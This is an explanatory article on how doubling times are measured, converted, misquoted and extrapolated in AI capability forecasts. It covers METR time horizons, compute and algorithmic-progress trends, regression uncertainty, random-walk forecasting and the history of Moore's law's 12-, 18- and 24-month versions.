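# Misquoted and Mismeasured Doubling Times in AI Forecasts

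## Doubling times and the dates computed from them

A doubling time is the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use doubling times for several quantities that have grown much faster. For many of their forecasts, they measure how fast a quantity has grown, state the result as a doubling time, assume that the growth continues, and compute the date on which the quantity reaches a level that matters. An error in measuring or copying the growth rate carries through to that date, and over a long extrapolation it can shift the date by years.

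### The quantities behind the forecasts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows because developers buy more and better chips and run them for longer.

Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives a simple example. If each year's innovations let researchers reach the same performance with half of the previous year's compute, effective compute doubles every 12 months even if training compute stays the same.

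A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on a task suite, a fixed set of mostly software tasks whose length it estimates largely by paying skilled people to attempt them. The name is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon describes how difficult a task the system can complete, not how long the system works alone. The system is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

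A timeline model uses trends and assumptions to calculate a date, or a distribution of dates, for an AI milestone. The simplest models extend one trend to one target. More elaborate models combine several trends, or draw the uncertain inputs at random thousands of times to produce a distribution of dates.

### Converting between units of growth

Authors state the same growth in different units. The growth rate is the number of doublings per year, which is 12 divided by the doubling time in months. The yearly multiple is 2 raised to the power of the growth rate. With a doubling time of seven months, a quantity doubles 12/7, or about 1.71, times a year and grows by a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles three times a year and grows eightfold. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly multiple. Some authors use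 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year.

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Yearly multiple | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4x | 0.15 |
| 12 months | 1 | 2x | 0.30 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8x | 0.45 |
| 7 months | 1.71 | 3.3x | 0.52 |
| 5.2 months | 2.31 | 5x | 0.69 |
| 4 months | 3 | 8x | 0.90 |
| 3.6 months | 3.33 | 10x | 1.00 |

For a falling quantity, such as the compute a task needs, the halving time plays the same part and the sums are identical.

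The choice of unit affects how large a change looks. "Eightfold a year instead of 3.3-fold" sounds more dramatic than "four months instead of seven", but both describe the same change. The doubling-time column is the most useful one here because forecast dates move in proportion to the doubling time. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, gives the growth of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 as 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Its 90% interval for the yearly multiple is 4x to 6x, which corresponds to doubling times of 6 to 4.6 months.

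Conversion also shows whether two figures agree, but not whether they measure the same thing. A February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, converts three published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models (a halving every 8 months, 4x a year and 3x a year) to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The post argues that the apparent agreement is an accident, since two of the estimates concern the compute needed to train a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

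Even rounding a doubling time changes the growth rate computed from it. METR (2026) gives the doubling time of the time-horizon trend over the whole period since 2019 as "196 days (7 months)". But 196 days is 6.4 months, which implies growth of 3.6 times a year rather than the 3.3 implied by 7 months.

### The forecast formula

Suppose a quantity doubles at a steady pace. After n doublings it stands at 2^n times its present level, so the number of doublings needed to reach a target is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between target and present level. Each doubling takes one doubling time. Hence:

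time remaining = doubling time × log₂(target / present level)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon measure, includes an example calculation. It starts from OpenAI's model o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. The target is one month of human work, counted as 167 working hours, which is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings. At the past doubling time of 218 days, eight doublings take 4.8 years from the release of o1.

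The formula can also be used to calculate the level expected on a given date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast of this kind from January 2026. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, and growth of a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours in case recent growth was faster than the long-run trend. Within weeks, METR had measured a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. That model came out two and a half months after the one measured at five hours, and with a doubling time of seven months the horizon would have reached only 6.4 hours. The measurement was very noisy, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could not by itself establish the growth rate.

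Later evidence favoured the faster rate. In November 2026 METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, five hours becomes about 50 in a year. METR had lengthened its task suite in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but the main fault in the January calculation seems to have been the rate.

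The formula treats every doubling as equal, but there is some reason to doubt this for time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. A forecaster who applies the pace of the first step to the second will predict too early a date unless progress speeds up.

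### A wrong level and a wrong rate

Errors in the formula's two measured inputs, the present level and the doubling time, affect the forecast differently. If the present level is wrong by some factor, the forecast has the same number of doublings too many or too few, whatever the target. An error in the doubling time changes the length of every remaining doubling. In the o1 example, Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the starting level would delay the one-month mark by one doubling, or 0.6 years. Doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

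Larger errors in level still move the forecast date fairly little. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a tenfold error, which "only changes the arrival time by around 2 years". A tenfold error is log₂(10), or 3.3, doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. The post's conclusion that forecasts are fairly robust to large measurement errors is right for errors that affect all the measurements alike.

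If the level stays the same but the doubling time is three and a half months instead of seven, the eight doublings to a one-month horizon take 28 months instead of 56. A twofold error in the doubling time therefore moves the date by 28 months, more than the tenfold error in the level did.

The distance to the target determines whether an error in the present level or in the doubling time shifts the date more. Halving the doubling time halves the time left to reach the target. A level error does the same if it removes half of the remaining doublings, which happens when its size is the square root of the ratio between the target and the present level. A tenfold level error therefore matches a halved doubling time when the target is 100 times the present level. It shifts the date more than a halved doubling time for nearer targets, and less for farther ones.

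The table below uses figures from late 2026 and starts from a one-week horizon, counting a working week as 40 hours and a working year as 2,000. The last column assumes that the true starting level is a tenth of the measured one and that the doubling time is still 3.6 months.

| Target time horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 7 months | Added by the slower rate | Added by a tenfold level error |
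|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7.4 months | 14.4 months | 7.0 months | 12.0 months |
| One year | 5.6 | 20.3 months | 39.5 months | 19.2 months | 12.0 months |
| Ten years | 9.0 | 32.3 months | 62.8 months | 30.5 months | 12.0 months |

For a one-month horizon, whether "a week" correctly describes what current systems can do matters more than the doubling time, but for a one-year horizon the doubling time already matters more.

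*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis including the uncertainty in human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another shifted the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because an error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. In the formula, a factor of 2.3 in the time horizon moves the computed date by 1.2 doubling times, and a 10% error in the doubling time moves it that much only when the target is 12 doublings away.

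That would make the rate the safer of the two inputs, but the check covers only one source of error. The choice of years to fit can change a doubling time by far more than 10%. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that could not be tested with the available data. If METR's stronger human testers tended to get the harder tasks, the error would differ between short and long tasks, and the slope would change too.

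### Rates that multiply

Several quantities in AI forecasts are products of others. When quantities multiply, their growth rates in doublings per year add. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5x a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49x a year. These rates equal 1.81 and 0.58 doublings a year. Their sum, 2.39 doublings or 5.2x a year, is close to the 5x that Epoch AI reports for training compute, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023.

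Gains in algorithmic efficiency add to the growth in training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, which is 1.5 doublings of effective compute a year. If that pace still held, training compute at 2.3 doublings a year and algorithms at 1.5 would together give 3.8, which is a doubling time of just over three months and a yearly multiple of about 14. Ho and colleagues' rule for combining doubling times directly is to add their reciprocals and take the reciprocal of the sum. Adding or averaging the doubling times themselves gives the wrong result. The average of 5.2 and 8 months, for example, is 6.6 months, about twice the correct figure.

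Adding growth rates also makes the total less sensitive to uncertainty in each one. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, nearly a factor of three. If training compute grows at a fixed 5x a year, the doubling time of effective compute ranges only from 2.5 to 3.8 months.

Hernandez and Brown made an early calculation of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the training compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. That is 18.2 doublings from training compute plus 4.6 from efficiency. They called this part of their work more speculative than the rest, partly because the efficiency figure came from a single image-recognition task.

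The addition is valid only if no gain is counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how double counting could happen. A company runs its chips at 60% of their capacity, then buys more, and utilization drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. If the company counts this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute, it has counted the same progress twice, and the combined doubling time is too short.

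### Misquoted and mismeasured figures

A doubling time in a forecast can be wrong because it was misquoted or because it was mismeasured. A misquoted figure is one that the source did not give, or gave for another quantity or period. A mismeasured figure is quoted accurately but is wrong in the source or measures something narrower than the forecast needs. Anyone can correct a misquotation by checking the source, but correcting a mismeasurement takes new data or a new analysis, and experts may disagree about whether the figure needs correcting.

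Coverage of METR's November 2026 update includes an example of the first kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, and Faisal repeats the figure. Kwa and colleagues, who published the original plot, reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and added that growth might have sped up in 2024. Four months is a later METR estimate for models released in 2024 and 2025, as the post *METR Time Horizons* explains. Over the eight doublings in the o1 example, using four months instead of seven makes the computed date two years earlier.

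Kwa and colleagues also repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, and found a considerably shorter doubling time than on their own tasks. They attributed the difference to a mismeasurement of the human times, which are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Leaving out those hours shortens an easy task by a much larger share than a hard one. The older, weaker models manage only the easy tasks, so their time horizons are understated the most, and the trend line from them to the newer models is too steep. Multiplying all the times by the same factor would not fix this, because the proportional error is larger for easier tasks.

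The 8-month halving time covers only progress in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Ho and colleagues measured that progress by how well models predict text, and they explicitly excluded later improvements such as fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason in steps. A timeline model that uses eight months as the rate for all algorithmic progress therefore leaves out those gains.

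## Estimating a growth rate from few data points

Even a correctly quoted doubling time is an estimate. Analysts compute it from dated measurements that never lie exactly on an exponential curve. When the measurements are few or cover a short period, quite different doubling times fit them about equally well.

### Fitting a line through logarithms

Analysts usually estimate a growth rate by taking the base-2 logarithm of each measurement and plotting it against the date. An increase of one on the vertical axis is then one doubling, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate in doublings per year. Ordinary least squares finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points, and 12 divided by its slope is the doubling time in months.

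Suppose that four systems, released a year apart, have time horizons of 1, 4, 4 and 16 minutes. The logarithms are 0, 2, 2 and 4. To get the slope, the analyst multiplies each logarithm by its distance in years from the middle date, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the squared distances:

(−1.5×0 − 0.5×2 + 0.5×2 + 1.5×4) / 5 = 1.2 doublings a year

That is a doubling time of 10 months. The first and last systems influence the slope most because they are farthest from the middle. The points miss the line by 0.2 to 0.6 doublings, and their scatter (the standard deviation of the misses) is about 0.6 doublings.

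### The standard error of the slope

Because of the scatter, another set of systems following the same trend would have given a somewhat different slope. The standard error measures how much the slope would typically vary. *Properties of Regression Coefficient Estimators*, a statistics text, gives it as the scatter divided by the standard deviation of the dates and by the square root of n − 1, where n is the number of points. For points spaced evenly over a measurement window of L years, with scatter s, this is roughly:

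standard error ≈ s × √12 / (L × √n)

The √12 appears because dates spread evenly over L years have a standard deviation of about L/√12. The measurement window is the span of dates from which the analyst takes data points for the fit.

The table shows two cases with a scatter of one doubling, meaning a typical point lies at half or twice the value on the line. The 95% range of the growth rate extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

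| | 12 points over 6 years | 6 points over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 1.75 doublings a year | 3 doublings a year |
| Standard error | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 95% range of growth rate | 1.42 to 2.08 | 1.15 to 4.85 |
| Doubling time | 6.9 months | 4 months |
| 95% range of doubling time | 5.8 to 8.4 months | 2.5 to 10.4 months |

The eight doublings in the o1 example would take 46 to 67 months based on the six-year record, and 20 to 83 months based on the 18-month record. The estimated doubling time is 6.9 months from the longer record and 4 months from the shorter one, but this difference is weak evidence that growth has sped up. It amounts to 1.25 doublings a year, which is only 1.3 times its standard error, so chance alone could easily produce it.

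The second estimate is less precise mostly because its window is shorter. Halving the window doubles the standard error, and offsetting that takes four times as many points. An 18-month record would need 192 points to match the precision of 12 points over six years.

These ranges are still too narrow for very small samples, because the scatter is itself an estimate. Six points leave only four degrees of freedom (n − 2, by the rule in OnlineStatBook), which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78. The exact standard error is a little smaller than the rough formula gives, which partly offsets this. With both corrections, the 12-point range hardly changes, at 5.7 to 8.5 months, but the six-point range becomes 2.3 to 15.2 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's interval for its trend since 2023 as 107 to 161 days, which is much narrower, but that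 window is about twice as long.

Some quantities scatter much more around their trend than others. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits lines to data on frontier models released between 2010 and 2024. The training compute of 47 models gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95% range of 5.1 to 5.5. The number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) in 40 models gives 8.9 months, with a range of 7.2 to 11.6. The time spans and sample sizes are similar, so most of the difference in precision comes from scatter. If the models were evenly spaced in time, the ranges would imply a scatter of a little over one doubling for training compute and about four doublings for parameters.

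### Why the range of a doubling time is lopsided

The range of the growth rate is symmetric around the estimate, but the range of the doubling time extends further on the slow side, because the doubling time in months is 12 divided by the number of doublings a year. In the 18-month case, adding 1.85 doublings a year to the estimate shortens the doubling time from 4 months to 2.5, while subtracting 1.85 lengthens it to 10.4. The doubling-time range for parameters is also uneven, reaching 1.7 months below the estimate and 2.7 months above it.

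As the lower end of the growth rate's range approaches zero, the upper end of the doubling time's range goes to infinity. This happens with the four systems in the first example. The standard error is 0.28 doublings a year, and with two degrees of freedom the multiplier is 4.3, so the growth rate's range runs from just below zero to 2.4. The data are compatible with a doubling time of five months and also with no growth at all. An analyst should therefore calculate the range for the growth rate first and then convert its two ends, because a "plus or minus" on the doubling time makes late dates look less likely than they are.

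### Assumptions that fail in practice

The standard error formula assumes that the errors are independent, the points are a fair sample, their dates are right, and the analyst chose the measurement window without looking at the data. All four assumptions are questionable for AI trends.

Errors are unlikely to be independent when one group measures every system in the same way. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited a sample of the public evidence behind AI forecasts and traced 52 of the sample's 71 quantitative results to METR's time-horizon programme. Costa argues that 52 results from one collection of tasks are not 52 independent replications. An error shared by neighbouring systems but not by later ones changes the slope of the trend line. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that could have this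 effect. Within it, small differences in ability produce large differences in the estimated time horizon, and systems released around the same time tend to fall there together. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself. If half of each error carries over to the next, the standard error for 12 points is about 1.4 times what the formula gives, and the six-year range widens from 5.8–8.4 months to 5.4–9.4 months.

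Many AI trend lines include only systems that beat every earlier one on release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits its frontier trend this way, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this as the default in earlier analyses by Epoch AI and METR. This method suits questions about the frontier, but a system is more likely to set a record when its measurement error happens to be positive. A constant bias would shift the trend line without changing its slope, but the bias grows if developers release more contenders each year. With a measurement error of one doubling, the better of two equally capable systems will look 0.6 doublings too capable on average, and the best of ten will look 1.5 too capable. Going from two contenders to ten would therefore add almost a full doubling of apparent progress. This would add 0.16 doublings a year to a trend measured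 over six years and 0.65 a year to one measured over 18 months.

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to test how much the selection mattered. One version used all the main numbered releases from three large developers, whether or not they set records. Another filled in daily values between records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four, which suggests that selection did not create the acceleration Epoch AI found.

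Trend plots also tend to date a system by its release, although its developer finished training it earlier. A constant delay shifts the whole line to the right without changing its slope, but a shrinking delay makes the line overstate the rate of progress in training. If training dates span 18 months and the delay falls from six months to three over that time, the release dates span only 15 months, and the fitted growth rate is 3.6 doublings a year instead of 3. Release dates are appropriate for forecasting when systems will reach the public, but the delay cannot shrink forever, so its boost to the growth rate is temporary.

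### Choosing a break date

An analyst who sees the later points rising faster may fit one line before a break and another after it. The ordinary standard errors of these lines are valid only if the analyst fixed the break date in advance. Usually a program tries many dates and keeps the one with the best fit, which tends to be one where chance exaggerates the difference in slopes. Ten independent tests at the 5% significance level produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests of neighbouring dates overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. A fair test is to repeat the whole search on simulated data with no break and count how often it finds a difference as large as the one in the real data.

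Published break dates for AI progress differ by up to eight months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and finds growth 90% faster from April 2024. It also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, dates the faster trend from February or March 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI split the index by type of model. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. This split is less arbitrary than a break date found by searching the data, because the reason for it comes from outside the data. However, the arrival of reasoning models coincided with several other changes in how developers trained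 and ran their systems.

Predicting later data is a harder test than fitting past data. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability up to a cut-off date, scored each curve mainly on the following six months, then repeated this with later cut-offs. Three of the measures, including METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best-scoring approach fitted one straight line to reasoning models and another to other models, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, from the coding benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. There is therefore good evidence that growth sped up, at least in programming and mathematics. The current rate is less certain, because several other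 accelerating curves also predicted well and Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

### Trends as random walks

A straight-line fit treats every deviation as temporary. If one system lands two doublings above the line, the forecast for the next is still on the line. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) instead treats deviations as permanent. It models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the resulting level.

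A forecast from this model starts at the latest value and grows at the average yearly change over the record. That average depends only on the first and last values, so adding data points between them does not improve it. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of one doubling, the average over six years has a standard error of 1/√6, or 0.41 doublings a year. For a growth rate of 1.75 doublings a year, the 95% range of the doubling time is 4.7 to 12.6 months, compared with 5.8 to 8.4 months for the straight-line fit with 12 points.

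Farmer and Lafond's formula for the error of the forecast is:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The second term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The two terms are equal when τ = m, and the second is larger in longer forecasts. The table gives the typical error, the square root of the formula, in multiples of K.

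| Years ahead | 5-year record | 15-year record | 30-year record | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 4.5 |

K also has to be estimated from the record. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond multiply the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it for a five-year record. They also replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which assigns a higher probability to large errors.

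### How the formula did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the unit costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, solar modules, milk and DNA sequencing. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only data from before that date, then comparing the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes.

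The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained the excess by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. A carry-over of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all distances. But they chose that figure to fit the errors, and direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, so the cause of the extra error is not settled.

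Forecast errors shrank as the record grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by roughly the amount expected if each technology's underlying rate is constant. This is a reason to be cautious about fitting only the last year or two of an AI trend. Discarding older data improves a forecast only if the rate has changed enough to outweigh the lost precision.

The selection of technologies probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their full records, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The data also include no technology that improved as fast as recent AI trends. The fastest, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months, and transistors took about 17 months. Faster-improving technologies had larger yearly shocks, so if AI follows the same pattern,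 its trends should be harder to forecast than most.

Even a long record leaves a wide range of plausible forecasts. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of solar module prices, which had fallen by about 10% a year, to project a roughly fivefold further fall between 2013 and 2030. They still estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Earlier and later tests

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. They compared six proposed laws of progress, including a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production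 usually grew exponentially, and when it does, each law implies the other. A more elaborate law that combined them fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws.

Nagy and colleagues used ordinary straight-line fits and reported that these gave more stable errors than forecasts starting from the latest value. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk, which starts from the latest value, was more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts. AI time horizons probably have features of both models. A new training method produces a lasting gain, as in a random walk, but an error in measuring one system need not affect the next. A random-walk forecast starting from METR's very noisy measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 would carry all of that measurement error forward.

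*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended the error formula to Wright's law and tested it on 51 products and technologies. The two laws again performed about equally well. In about half the cases, a straight-line fit of cost against cumulative production showed signs of spurious regression, in which two series that merely drift appear closely related. The researchers therefore used yearly changes instead of levels.

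*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies, starting from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. Forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws came closer than experts' estimates, and their ranges included the observed cost more often. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Farmer and Lafond had found that forecasts more than 11 years ahead slightly overestimated progress, so these results do not support a general correction towards faster or slower progress.

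*The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) blames unreliable technology forecasts on overfitting, biased data selection and ad hoc assumptions. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, November 2026) reports that Farmer and Lafond's method has so far done well for renewable energy, with costs typically inside its 95% intervals.

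Baumgärtner and Farmer also describe a case in which extending one overall trend would mislead. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so they expect the price of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. The decline slows because these costs add together, whereas training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply.

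## Moore's law and other misquoted figures

People have quoted Moore's law with doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months, and applied it to quantities as different as components per chip and computer speed. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, published the 12- and 24-month figures but denied ever giving the 18-month one. Around 2000, writers forecasting when computers would match the human brain relied on different versions of the law, and the choice could move their dates by decades.

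### Doubling every year

In 1965, when Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, integrated circuits, which combine several components on one piece of silicon, still cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts. Moore wanted to convince customers that integrated circuits would become cheaper. Putting more components on a chip spreads its cost over more of them but also makes a defect more likely, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at about 50 and wrote that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components in 1975. That is about 2^16, or one doubling for every year since the single transistor of 1959.

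The line behind Moore's forecast had five points. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* identifies them from a museum curator's research. They are Fairchild products with 1 component in 1959, 7 in 1962, 18 in 1963, 34 in 1964 and 58 in 1965. A straight-line fit to the logarithms gives 1.00 doublings a year, with a 95% range of 0.88 to 1.12 (three degrees of freedom), or a doubling time of 10.7 to 13.7 months. Over ten years, 58 components would grow to 25,000 at the slow end of that range and 136,000 at the fast end.

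Much of this precision comes from the first point, which was a 1959 transistor rather than an integrated circuit. Without it, the estimated rate hardly changes, but the range of the doubling time widens to between 8 and 20 months. The last point was a laboratory device that Fairchild had not yet put on sale. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled that he "never expected my extrapolation to be very precise".

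Moore's forecast was good. By his later count, repeated in the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015), the next ten years brought nine doublings instead of ten, or one every 13 months. Then the rate fell by about half. The range calculated from the five points could not have indicated this slowdown, because it measures only the scatter around a constant trend.

### Doubling every two years

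Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser, which together account for a 640-fold increase. Yearly doubling implied about 65,000-fold, so Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant removing wasted space. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from cleverness and predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

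The two-year figure is itself rounded. A 640-fold increase over 16 years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months. Moore explained in 2006 that cleverness had contributed nearly half of the progress and that he had rounded this up to half for simplicity.

Moore also got the timing of the change wrong. He gave the old rate five more years because Intel was developing charge-coupled memories that he thought would keep complexity doubling every year. These memories failed commercially because radiation from their own packaging could erase stored bits, and growth slowed at once. A forecast that assumed yearly doubling until 1980 and two-year doubling afterwards would have been 2.5 doublings too high from 1980 onwards. At the slower pace, that error would have put every later milestone five years too early.

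The quantity had changed as well. Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of the law, points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore's 1965 forecast concerned the chips with the lowest cost per component, but the 1975 revision concerned the most complex chips anyone made. Tuomi also questions the last data point. That chip stored 16,384 bits, but it appears on the graph at about 32,000 components and enters the calculation as about 64,000. The discrepancy affects how much progress Moore attributed to cleverness, but it has little effect on the two-year estimate, because that depends on chip area and line width, which Moore measured separately.

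### The origin of "18 months"

In *Gordon E. Moore*, a September 1997 interview in Scientific American, Moore said he had predicted that the doubling time would change from one year to two, and added, "I never said 18 months". Many accounts credit that figure to David House, an Intel manager. They usually say he predicted in 1975 that chip performance would double every 18 months because chips would have more and faster transistors.

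The best support for this account is Moore's recollection. In an interview that Intel published in 2005, he said that House had started from a two-year doubling of complexity, allowed for faster transistors, and arrived at 18 months for computer performance. The arithmetic is plausible. Doubling every 18 months means two-thirds of a doubling a year, and transistor counts that double every 24 months contribute half a doubling. Faster transistors would have to supply the remaining sixth of a doubling, or 12% a year.

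The 1975 date is more doubtful. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Dave House* (2004), House says he joined Intel in February 1974 to work on memory chips and moved to microprocessor marketing at the beginning of 1976. Forecasting processor performance in 1975 would have been outside his job, although he was already asking for the transfer. Moore was also recalling the event some thirty years later.

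It is also unclear whether the popular figure comes from House's estimate. According to Tuomi, people applied the 18-month figure to transistor counts in the 1980s and to processor power only in the early 1990s. If the figure began as an estimate of performance, one would expect the opposite order. Microprocessor Report (2004), a trade newsletter, gives a simpler explanation: people compared Moore's 12 months with his 24 and settled on the midpoint. The Los Angeles Times credits House but says he predicted that complexity, rather than performance, would double every 18 months. Neither publication cites a document from the 1970s. House probably did make such an estimate, but the evidence does not establish when.

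### How far the versions diverge

Doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months sound similar and give similar results over two or three years. But over 20 years, a 12-month doubling time gives about a hundred times as much growth as an 18-month one and about a thousand times as much as a 24-month one.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Growth in 20 years | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
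| 12 months | 20 | 1,048,576x | 20 years |
| 18 months | 13.3 | 10,321x | 30 years |
| 24 months | 10 | 1,024x | 40 years |

Microprocessor Report compared the versions of Moore's law with real chips, starting from 50 transistors in 1965. Doubling every 12 months would put 27.4 trillion transistors on a 2004 processor, doubling every 18 months would put 3.3 billion, and doubling every 24 months would put 37 million. Intel's 2004 processors had between 125 million and 592 million. The newsletter judged the 24-month version the most accurate.

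The actual counts imply an average doubling time of 20 to 22 months over the 39 years. This falls between Moore's two figures, but growth slowed in the 1970s, and the average does not describe the pace before or after the change. If the most complex chip of 1975 had about 32,000 components, the doubling time was about 13 months before that year and 25 to 29 months after it. The later figure is probably a little too long, since processors are less dense than the memory chip that sets the 1975 level. In the same way, when an analyst fits one line across any change in the growth rate, the fitted rate may match the whole record and still be wrong for the years ahead.

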